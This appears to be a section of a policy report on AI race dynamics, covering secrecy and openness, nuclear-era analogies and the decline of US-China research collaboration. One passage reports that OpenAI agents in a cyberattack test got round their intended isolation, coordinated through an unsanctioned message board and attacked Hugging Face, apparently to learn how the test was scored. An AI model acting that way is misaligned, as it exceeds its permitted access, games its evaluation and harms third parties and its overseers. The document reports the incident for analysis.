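In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) argued that if developers shared their algorithms and source code, only differences in computing power and data would separate them, so more developers would be near the front. He worried most about the last stage before superintelligence. If engineers needed six more months to make an AI controllable after finishing the rest of it, a developer with a two-year lead could take that time, but a developer with a three-month lead could do this only by letting a less careful competitor overtake it. A safety measure that makes an AI run more slowly creates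 the same problem.

The 2013 model leads to a similar conclusion. At enmity 1, a leader that gives away enough to halve its lead from 0.2 to 0.1 also halves its own safety level. Adding competitors also raises the chance of disaster, from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five when µ and enmity are both 1 and capabilities are public.

Bostrom also gave reasons for openness. Outside researchers may find dangers that a developer has missed. He thought they would help more with safety than with capability, because it is easier to fool yourself about whether an AI is safe than about whether it works. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI to itself. If developers expect to share in those benefits even if they lose the race, they have less reason to put speed ahead of safety.

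Bostrom considered a compromise in which developers publish freely while advanced AI is far off and stop publishing when it gets close. Ideas published early under this plan would have spread anyway by the time they mattered. OpenAI has followed roughly this path. But Bostrom pointed out that a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not made a credible promise to share the benefits, so its rivals have little reason to relax.

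The argument for secrecy in the final stage also depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety. The leader could instead use the time to get further ahead, and outsiders who cannot see its work would find it hard to tell which it was doing. Secrecy about training methods is therefore easier to defend when a developer lets independent evaluators check how it is using its lead, as Anthropic partly did when it gave METR access to its internal data.

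### Which secrets are worth keeping?

Information is worth keeping secret from a rival if sharing it would increase the rival's dangerous capability more than it would reduce the risks both sides face. The table applies this test to six kinds of information.

| Information | What a rival could gain | How sharing could reduce shared risk | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model itself | Outsiders could test it more thoroughly | Strong for the most capable models |
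| Training methods | The means to build a similar model | Outsiders could find flaws in the design | Strong at the frontier, weak for methods already in wide use |
| Capability levels | Proof that something can be done | Less guessing, and more time to prepare | Mixed |
| Safety methods | Sometimes better performance | Fewer accidents everywhere | Usually weak |
| Incidents | Little, once the weakness has been fixed | Others can avoid the same failure | Weak after a short delay |
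| Intentions | Warning of future plans | Lower enmity, if the rival believes them | Usually weak |

The most detailed analysis of what rivals can safely share is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, including Trager. It identifies four dangers of cooperating with a rival on AI safety. Cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

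They then assessed four areas of research against these four dangers. They judged that rivals could cooperate most easily on verification (ways to check claims about an AI system) and on shared protocols, such as common safety procedures. Cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations is harder. A computing cluster built for safety research can also train dangerous models, and a test of whether a model can attack a country's power grid may reveal how the grid works. Verification can also reveal too much when inspectors see more than they came to check.

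Bucknall and colleagues assessed only the risks of cooperation and left the benefits for later work, so their results indicate what is least dangerous to share, which may differ from what is most useful. They found protocols relatively safe to share, but this is largely because protocols contain common knowledge, so sharing them may not prevent many accidents.

The case for keeping a model's weights secret depends on how capable the model is. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove many of its safeguards. This matters a lot if the model can break into computer systems, but much less if it is well behind what the rival already has. Even when the weights must stay secret, rivals can share ways of protecting them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common security standards, with each side keeping the details of its own defences secret. An American developer should want its Chinese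 competitors to have good security, because a criminal who steals a Chinese model could use it against Americans.

Capability levels are the hardest to classify. Bostrom thought that openness about them would help governments and the public prepare, but might also intensify a race. Merely announcing a capability can help competitors, as the release of OpenAI's o1 did. Methods for measuring capability can be more sensitive than the results. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of testers telling a language model to "think step by step" to find out the most it can do. The same instruction improved performance on many tasks, and some developers have built it into their models. A developer can often publish the result of a test for dangerous capabilities without explaining how it got the model to perform.

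Even a selfish state usually benefits from sharing safety methods. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version of their model in which the loser's precautions count as well as the winner's. This is closer to the situation in 2026, when several companies in both countries have released powerful models and any of them could cause an accident. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because it bears the full burden of them while its rival gets part of the benefit. With maximum enmity and no information about capabilities, the safety level can fall by half if both sides' precautions count equally. A state in that position benefits from making safety easier for its rival. The United States did something like this in the early 1960s, when it shared basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union.

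Some safety methods also make models more capable, though. Bucknall and colleagues cite the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which can make it less likely to give harmful answers but also makes it more useful. Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much else. Techniques for filtering dangerous requests or watching agents for signs of sabotage seem likely to meet that condition, but a training method that makes a model both safer and more capable may not.

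Bostrom also favoured openness about goals and plans, which he thought could build trust between developers. But a stated intention lowers enmity only if the rival can check it, so research on verification is more valuable than its modest technical content suggests.

### The withheld cryptography findings

In 2026 AI companies had to decide what to do with discoveries that could harm everyone, including their rivals. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that researchers had found with the company's Mythos Preview model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other targeted a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic shared the findings with the US government and industry partners before publishing both, according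 to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, which puts the cost of the AES run at about $100,000.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, whose National Security Agency (NSA) had urged a faster move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

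Withholding the methods was justified. Attackers could use them until organisations replace the vulnerable systems, and even Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing theirs until the first half of 2027. Defenders can replace the systems without knowing the methods. The secrecy would make sense even if China had no AI industry, because criminals could use the same attacks. The companies also told everyone that the weaknesses exist and that there is a remedy. That is the most useful part of the information, and Chinese banks can act on it as easily as American ones.

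Their reason for withholding the dates is harder to see. Dates don't help anyone break a code, although they might reveal how fast the companies' unreleased models are improving, and they would reveal how long the US government had known about the weaknesses. The NSA both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so a foreign government has reason to wonder whether the agency used the weaknesses before it warned anyone. Nothing in the joint statement suggests that it did, but withholding the dates makes the suspicion harder to dispel.

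Partial secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to know what to believe. On November 28, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) discussed speculation that AI companies were sitting on results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to doubt it. A week later, two companies confirmed that they were withholding some such results. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets before the government and the companies tried to calm them. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) described the joint statement as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption was imminent. So releasing more information probably reduced the alarm, as the argument about worst-case guesses would predict, but outside cryptographers still cannot check the reassurance.

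Some people wondered whether the companies should do this research at all. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, addressed this in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). Goldwasser, who discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, accepted careful disclosure but objected to slowing the research. She argued that people can trust a cryptographic system only because it has survived many attempts to break it. She added that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making them.

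It is unclear whether anyone in government proposed a slowdown. The NSA disputed reports that it had asked AI companies to pause their research on encryption (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

Goldwasser's argument is strong against a permanent halt. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests others could find them too. The discoveries also gave defenders a useful warning. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new cryptography several years from now, and they brought the date forward. Her argument is weaker against a short pause. If only a few developers can make such discoveries today, a delay of some months might let banks and governments replace vulnerable systems before anyone has an attack to steal, even if the discovery is bound to come eventually.

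Rivalry appears in this episode mostly as a reason to act quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs" and urged everyone to follow the NSA's advice. They also cited Goldwasser's point about adversaries to defend their research. They did not give foreign competition as a reason for withholding the methods, which they could justify without it.

### What OpenAI published after the Hugging Face attack

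In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. METR's investigation, published in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI said in its own report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

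These reports easily pass the test for sharing. A developer in Beijing or London that runs large numbers of agents could make the same mistake, and can now check whether its own agents have a way to communicate. The reports reveal little about how to train a more capable model. An attacker could have used details of any unrepaired weakness at Hugging Face, but a short delay for repairs would have dealt with that risk. Once OpenAI and METR had published, Chinese developers could learn from the incident without any agreement between the Chinese and American governments.

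The case is weak evidence that developers will report their failures voluntarily, because the agents attacked another company and OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident quiet. A similar failure that stayed inside a developer's own network might never become public. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles and so miss whatever reporters don't hear about. They suggest that countries agree on what counts as an incident and who should learn of it, so that national reporting systems can work together.

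The risk of lawsuits gives developers a reason to hide incidents that has nothing to do with China. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI*. A company's admission that it could have acted sooner is useful both to other developers and to anyone suing the company. Secrecy about incidents is among the hardest kinds to justify, and fear of lawsuits could sustain it even if everyone stopped talking about a race.

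## What did secrecy and race talk do during the nuclear rivalry?

The United States twice misjudged where it stood in a nuclear race. During the Second World War it hurried to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which had decided against a rushed program of its own. In the late 1950s many American leaders wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Critics of race framing cite both mistakes as warnings about AI. But the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of arms agreements while openly competing, so people who doubt that race talk prevents cooperation can cite the same history.

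### The race against a German bomb

After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, several of the physicists who first urged the United States to study an atomic bomb were refugees from Europe who feared that Hitler would be the only leader to have one. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) recounts that Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists on the German programme expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

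The Bulletin article accepts that American scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. It is harder to defend how few reconsidered later. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned its project, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the secret bomb laboratory in New Mexico. Very few of his colleagues did the same, although many had joined to beat Germany.

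We can learn little about race *talk* from this case. Germany would have hidden its programme whatever the Americans called the contest, and the fear of losing came from what physicists knew about uranium. But the case does suggest that a government with a reasonable fear of losing should keep checking whether that fear is still justified.

### Bohr's case for an open world

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and advised the atomic bomb project. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, explained Bohr's thinking in lectures that The New York Review of Books published in 1964. Bohr expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to collapse after the war and an arms race to follow. He thought that nobody could control atomic energy without an "open world", in which countries kept no secrets that might threaten each other's security.

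Bohr knew that openness would not come naturally to Stalin's government. He therefore wanted President Roosevelt to approach Stalin while the two countries were still allies and before anyone had a bomb, and to offer the Soviet Union a share in any industrial benefits. He warned in 1945 that if the Americans waited, the approach would look like coercion.

According to CERN Courier, Bohr urged leaders to consider sharing the technology with all nations, but in Oppenheimer's account, Bohr wanted private talks with Stalin first and no public announcement until the two sides had worked out controls. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but British prime minister Winston Churchill angrily refused.

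In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a short note, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). They rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" about the bomb, though by Oppenheimer's account Bohr had never suggested this. They also called for "the utmost secrecy" and for steps to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. According to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), the two men running the American project thought Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet about its more secret parts.

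Misunderstanding was only part of the reason. Churchill wanted Britain and the United States to keep the bomb to themselves, first to win the war and then to secure the peace. He had warned an American official that the Germans or the Russians "might win the race" and use the bomb to blackmail other countries, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. Churchill was describing a race with the Soviet Union while it was still an ally, and he used that race to argue for a partnership that excluded it.

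The secrecy had already failed against Stalin. He had found out about the British bomb project in September 1941, and by September 1943 Roosevelt knew that Soviet spies had penetrated the American one, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). The US Congress did not learn of the British-American agreement on atomic research until 1947. After Roosevelt died, responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park note, so the war secretary, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for one. It arrived with the letter *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

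Some of the secrecy was still worth keeping. In November 1945 Stalin's security chief, Lavrenty Beria, reported that he had sent a group to Denmark under a pretext to get information about the bomb from Bohr (Wilson Center, 1945). Soviet scientists evidently still wanted technical help, so the Americans had good reason to hide the bomb's design. They had much less reason to avoid discussing its existence with Stalin, who already knew about it.

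An early talk with Stalin would have had little downside, but it probably would not have prevented the arms race. Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr, wrote that nothing he knew about Stalin gave "any shred of hope" that Stalin would have responded. Nobody found out whether Oppenheimer was right, because at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a powerful new weapon and did not bring up controlling it.

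### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead between the United States and Russia in about half an hour. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. This feared disparity became known as the *missile gap*.

It grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. American observers counted 28 new Bison bombers at a Moscow air show in July 1955, and Air Force analysts reasoned that the Soviet Union must have built about twice that many. The official forecast for the early 1960s rose to 500. CIA economists then noticed that the bombers' tail numbers ended only in digits from 0 to 4. They concluded that the factory was building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, so the Soviet Union had only about half as many as the Air Force had estimated.

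The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. In December, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs as early as mid-1960, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a collection published for a CIA symposium, reprints an account by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who wrote that Air Force Intelligence simply changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

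The evidence soon stopped fitting the forecast. By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing most of the tests. Symington, a former Air Force secretary who was preparing to run for president, took him to see the CIA's director. An investigation found nothing to support Lanphier's claim. But he was right that a country about to deploy hundreds of missiles would have had to test more than six. He inferred that there must be hidden tests, whereas CIA analysts gradually came to think the forecast was wrong.

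Soviet boasting made the mistake harder to correct. In February 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June repeated this as fact. The table compares the forecasts the agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis established.

| Date | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
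|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Army and Navy came closer, predicting about 50 missiles by mid-1961. Other officials discounted their figures because both services competed with the Air Force for money. That suspicion was fair, but the Air Force had just as strong an interest in a high number. When the missiles weren't found, some Air Force officers claimed that the Soviet Union was hiding them in barns and medieval monasteries.

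American secrecy also prolonged the alarm. The senators who attacked President Eisenhower did not know that the intelligence agencies disagreed, or that U-2 spy planes were photographing the Soviet Union. Analysts at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, saw only Air Force figures after 1958. They tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with as few as 150 missiles and thought they were being cautious, unaware that the Army and Navy expected a third as many. Eisenhower had looked into the bomber mistake and doubted the new forecasts, but he could not fully explain why in public without revealing the U-2 flights.

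Spy satellites settled whether the Soviet Union was ahead of America in missiles. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. John F. Kennedy still campaigned that autumn on a missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour, and won. Roswell Gilpatric, then deputy defence secretary, recalled in an interview for WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that within about two months of Kennedy taking office, officials had concluded that America was ahead. The defence secretary embarrassed the White House by telling reporters so.

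By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force dissented and estimated about 50. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), which gives these figures, also shows that the Soviet threat was real, since the agencies counted about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe.

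Meanwhile the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union. By 1961 it had about 40 operational ICBMs, ten times the Soviet number, according to figures the Bulletin article quotes from Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who later regretted his part in the build-up. *High Noon* (Correll, 2012) puts the American lead at four or five to one, and notes that the United States also had new submarines armed with Polaris missiles. The build-up continued after the gap had disappeared, and by 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs. The false alarm cannot explain all of the build-up, because officials also expected the Soviet Union to build more missiles, which it did.

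The missile gap is strong evidence that secrecy can inflate a threat. Khrushchev's boasts worked because the Americans had almost nothing to check them against, but they also backfired by helping his opponents argue for a larger American arsenal. In its internal history, the CIA blamed the scare on the Soviet advances of 1957 and on public comparisons between forecast Soviet forces and planned American ones. It said its own estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The phrase "missile gap" gave Eisenhower's critics a simple way to accuse him of complacency, but nobody can say how much smaller the build-up would have been without it.

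### Agreements between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union reached several agreements during the Cold War, so race talk did not rule out cooperation. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. That August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967, during the race to the Moon. In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a treaty restricting defences against missiles and a five-year freeze on the number of missile launchers.

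None of these agreements required the two governments to trust each other. Each could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory. The test ban left out underground explosions, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections. SALT limited launchers because satellites could photograph them, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them. The CIA wrote in 1968 that it had been able to keep an accurate, up-to-date count of Soviet ICBM launchers since 1961, which would have been as useful for checking a treaty as for planning a war.

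The agreements had large gaps. Both countries kept testing underground. SALT did not limit warheads, which satellites could not count, so both sides put several on each missile.

This history also gives some support to critics of race framing. The hotline and the test ban came within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war. In a June 1963 speech, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced talks on a test ban. The softer language may have helped, but fear after the crisis could have produced both the speech and the treaty, and Kennedy was offering restraint from a position of known superiority. Race talk did not make agreement impossible, though it may have delayed it.

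### Sharing safety technology with an enemy

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks when the United States was willing to help rivals make their nuclear weapons safer. He starts from the dilemma that every country benefits if a rival's weapons are less likely to go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands, but explaining how to prevent this can reveal how its own weapons work.

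Ding argues that how countries can share safety technology depends largely on how complicated it is. A country can pass on a simple idea in a speech or a document, but a complicated safety system takes practical know-how that specialists can only teach by working together, which gives them more chances to leak secrets. Sharing complicated systems therefore depends on scientists who already know and trust each other.

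He tested this on four cases. Between 1961 and 1963, at one of the most dangerous points of the Cold War, the United States shared basic safety and security technology with the Soviet Union. It withheld complex technology from the Soviet Union between 1971 and 1973, even though relations were better by then, and it withheld complex technology from China in the 1990s. But it shared complex technology with Russia between 1994 and 2007, after weapons scientists from the two countries had built close ties.

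The two Soviet cases are the most useful comparison, because hostility alone would predict the opposite result. The Russian case is harder to interpret. The Cold War had ended and Washington was worried about poorly guarded Russian weapons, so politics might explain the sharing just as well as the scientists' friendships do. Four cases are too few to separate these causes.

In China's case, contact between scientists was not enough to sustain cooperation. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, took part in the American laboratories' exchanges with China. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer that was "eager to learn". The exchanges broke down in 1999 amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs. Cooperation on guarding nuclear material later resumed, and in 2016 the two countries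 opened a joint training centre outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, competition has since derailed official talks on nuclear security, but experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

### Which lessons carry over to AI?

*Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the German bomb and the missile gap to warn people against assuming that they are in a race to AGI. The warning is sensible, but in both examples the fear turned out to be wrong, and the Americans also underestimated a rival. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. The Bulletin article draws a more careful lesson, that governments should gather as much intelligence as they can before they sprint.

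Checking a rival's claims is easier for some parts of AI than it was for missiles. American officials could not inspect a Soviet ICBM, but anyone can download a leading Chinese model and test it, so a false claim about a gap between released models should be exposed quickly. Claims about unreleased models and military systems are harder to check, which makes bluffing easier. The Bulletin article cites Missy Cummings, an AI expert, who argues that advances in AI are fairly easy to fake and that rivals might then spend heavily trying to match something that does not exist. The problem of the missing missiles could also return, because an official who suspects China of running a secret AGI project can treat the lack of evidence as a sign that the project is well hidden, and satellites cannot rule it out.

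That is also why SALT is a poor guide to limiting AI. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show which models its chips are training or detect copies of a model. SALT could freeze launchers at a fixed number, whereas the Stimson Center points out that AI development is continuous and diffuse, without clear milestones like reaching orbit. SALT also came 15 years after the first ICBM test, which would be a very long wait in AI. The hotline is a better precedent, because the two governments agreed on it within eight months of the Cuban missile crisis and it didn't require them to count weapons.

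The nuclear lesson about sharing safety technology also applies differently to AI, because private companies hold much of the knowledge about making AI safe. Governments controlled nuclear safety devices and could decide whether to give them away. AI companies can publish simple safety methods without a rival government's cooperation. If Ding is right, more complicated methods will not spread unless engineers from American and Chinese companies can work together. Those engineers work for competitors, so they have commercial reasons for secrecy that nuclear scientists did not have.

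Much of the damage from the missile gap came about because officials classified the doubts while the alarming numbers leaked. Symington and the analysts at RAND never had the full range of intelligence estimates. If American intelligence agencies disagree today about how close China is to AGI, officials could publish the range of their estimates without revealing how they got them.

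## Has scientific collaboration between the United States and China shrunk?

Joint research by American and Chinese scientists has shrunk since about 2019 in the technologies that governments care about most. It is less clear whether joint AI research has shrunk. Counts of joint AI papers differ on whether the number fell in 2021, and later evidence that their share fell is stronger than the evidence that their number did. Governments deliberately discouraged some joint research, mainly because they feared espionage, and their restrictions mostly applied to science in general.

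### Joint papers on AI

The number of AI papers with authors from both the United States and China probably stopped growing quickly around 2021, but it is doubtful that it fell that year. *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*, by Feng, reported Stanford figures showing a fall from more than 10,000 papers in 2020 to about 9,660 in 2021. Stanford's next annual report instead showed a rise of 2.1 per cent in 2021, the smallest since 2010, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, also found a small rise, of about 3 per cent.

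A more recent count covers NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. Will Knight of WIRED found that 141 of the 5,290 papers from 2025 involved collaboration between American and Chinese labs, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. The share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The trend can also depend on which country's papers are counted. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers 496,577 papers published between 1990 and 2021. American papers became more likely to have Chinese co-authors, while Chinese papers became slightly less likely to have American ones after 2017. Both can happen at once because Chinese output grew much faster. By 2025 China was producing 35.9 per cent of the world's AI papers and the United States 12.0 per cent, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating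 AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). The same joint papers therefore make up about three times as large a share of American output as of Chinese output.

The evidence of a decline is stronger after 2021. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications and found that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021 and that a "strategic bifurcation" followed from 2022 to 2025. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* links a fall in the share of machine learning papers with international coauthors between 2020 and 2024 to fewer papers coauthored by Chinese and American researchers.

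### Science as a whole

Across all fields, the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors peaked at 26.6 per cent in 2018 and had fallen by about 7 percentage points by 2023, Scientific American reported. Most of the drop came from papers with American co-authors, whose share fell by 6.4 points from its 2017 peak, more than for any other country in the analysis.

The share can fall even if people keep working together. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) gives counts from another database that show how. The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

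| China's scientific papers | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 604,000 | 1,310,000 |
| Chinese authors only | 464,000 | 1,080,000 |
| With foreign co-authors | 140,000 | 230,000 |
| Share with foreign co-authors | 23% | 18% |

Chinese papers with foreign co-authors rose by almost two thirds, but papers with only Chinese authors more than doubled. These figures cover all of China's foreign partners, so work with Americans could have fallen even as the total rose.

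The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, found that collaboration has shrunk. Its analysis, *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, draws on more than seven million papers in 74 critical technologies, including AI. Joint American and Chinese work peaked in 2019. Americans took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016, but in just over a quarter by the time of the analysis. The United States was still China's largest research partner.

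ASPI also measured the *intensity* of collaboration, which it defined as

joint output / √(American output × Chinese output).

By this measure, collaboration between the two countries is gradually falling back towards its 2005 level. The adjustment is meant to correct for growth in research output, but that growth can still lower the measure. If Chinese output doubles while American output and joint work stay the same, intensity falls by 29 per cent even though nobody has ended a collaboration. The unadjusted figures are more convincing evidence of a decline, because they also fell after 2019, and growth in China's domestic research cannot cause that fall by arithmetic alone.

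### Researchers on the move

The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It fell by 80 per cent in the last year alone, which implies a decline of only about 45 per cent before then. The country's net gain of AI authors and inventors, measured as a twelve-month average, dropped from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

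These numbers are weak evidence of a split with China because they cover talent outside China. They show that the United States has become less attractive to researchers from countries such as India and Germany, and rivalry with China is an unlikely reason for a German engineer to stay at home.

The best evidence on movement between the two countries concerns scientists of Chinese descent in all fields. In *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues tracked scientists' careers through the institutions listed on more than 200 million papers. Departures from the United States rose by 75 per cent after 2018, and two thirds of those who left went to China, according to a summary by Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy. Xie and colleagues chose 2018 as the dividing line because of the US Justice Department's actions that year.

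### The China Initiative

In late 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to investigate economic espionage and intellectual property theft. ASPI notes that at first it mainly prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties when they applied for federal grants. The South China Morning Post reported that officials investigated at least 150 scientists and charged about two dozen. Most of the cases against scientists of Chinese descent ended in acquittals or hung juries, according to Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*. The department closed the programme in early 2022, citing a perception that it treated people of Chinese origin as disloyal.

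The 75 per cent rise in departures comes from comparing departures before and after the programme began, without a matched group of scientists whom the programme did not affect. Departures had already been increasing, so some of the rise would have happened anyway. The pandemic also began about a year after the programme did.

Surveys make it more likely that the investigations played a part. Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent, of whom 61 per cent had considered leaving the United States and 45 per cent were avoiding applying for federal grants. Between May and July 2021, the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100 (2021), an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, surveyed scientists of Chinese and other descent at leading universities. Of those of Chinese descent, 42 per cent said the crackdown had affected their plans to stay, according to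 Times Higher Education's *Ethnic Chinese scientists fear heavy US surveillance*. The article put the number who had left at up to 1,000. Many more people therefore considered leaving than left.

Collaboration suffers when scientists give up federal grants or drop Chinese partners to avoid an investigation. But these scientists feared prosecutors, and they worked in every field, including many that nobody describes as a race.

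### Visas, grants and a conference

Other American restrictions have also covered much more than AI. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support Beijing's policy of sharing civilian technology with its military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields. Chen (2026) reported in *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* that the number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen steadily in recent years. China has also limited its AI researchers' travel, as described earlier.

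In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 science agreement. The Biden administration narrowed it, removing provisions that had encouraged ties between institutions outside government channels. The new text also excludes critical and emerging technologies, which rules out most work on AI. These changes probably had little effect on the number of joint papers, because researchers rarely need a government agreement to write papers together, and joint work had begun to fall five years earlier.

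A rule that the White House budget office proposed in May 2026 could restrict collaboration much more (OMB, 2026). It would stop researchers from spending federal grants on collaborations with foreign countries or organisations that the rule covers. An agency head could make exceptions, and researchers could still use other money. The rule is modelled on the Wolf Amendment of 2011, which stops NASA from spending money on bilateral projects with China. Clare Zhang (2026) points out in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* that the new rule would also cover multilateral projects. The advocacy group Stand Up for Science argues that a single Chinese member could force American grant holders out of a large international project. Cole Donovan, the group's director of science policy, expects universities to limit their foreign ties even where they could ask for an exception.

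About 88 per cent of 50,000 public comments on the proposed rule were negative, according to a Washington Post analysis relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). The rule would also give political appointees more power over grants, so many of those comments may have had little to do with China. Congress has blocked the rule until December 11, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from AIBS, an association of biologists that opposes it. A bill introduced in May, the SIRA Act, would forbid spending federal funds on work with blacklisted Chinese entities. It would cover co-authored papers and the joint supervision of students, according to *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026) in Science and Technology Daily, another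 Chinese state publication.

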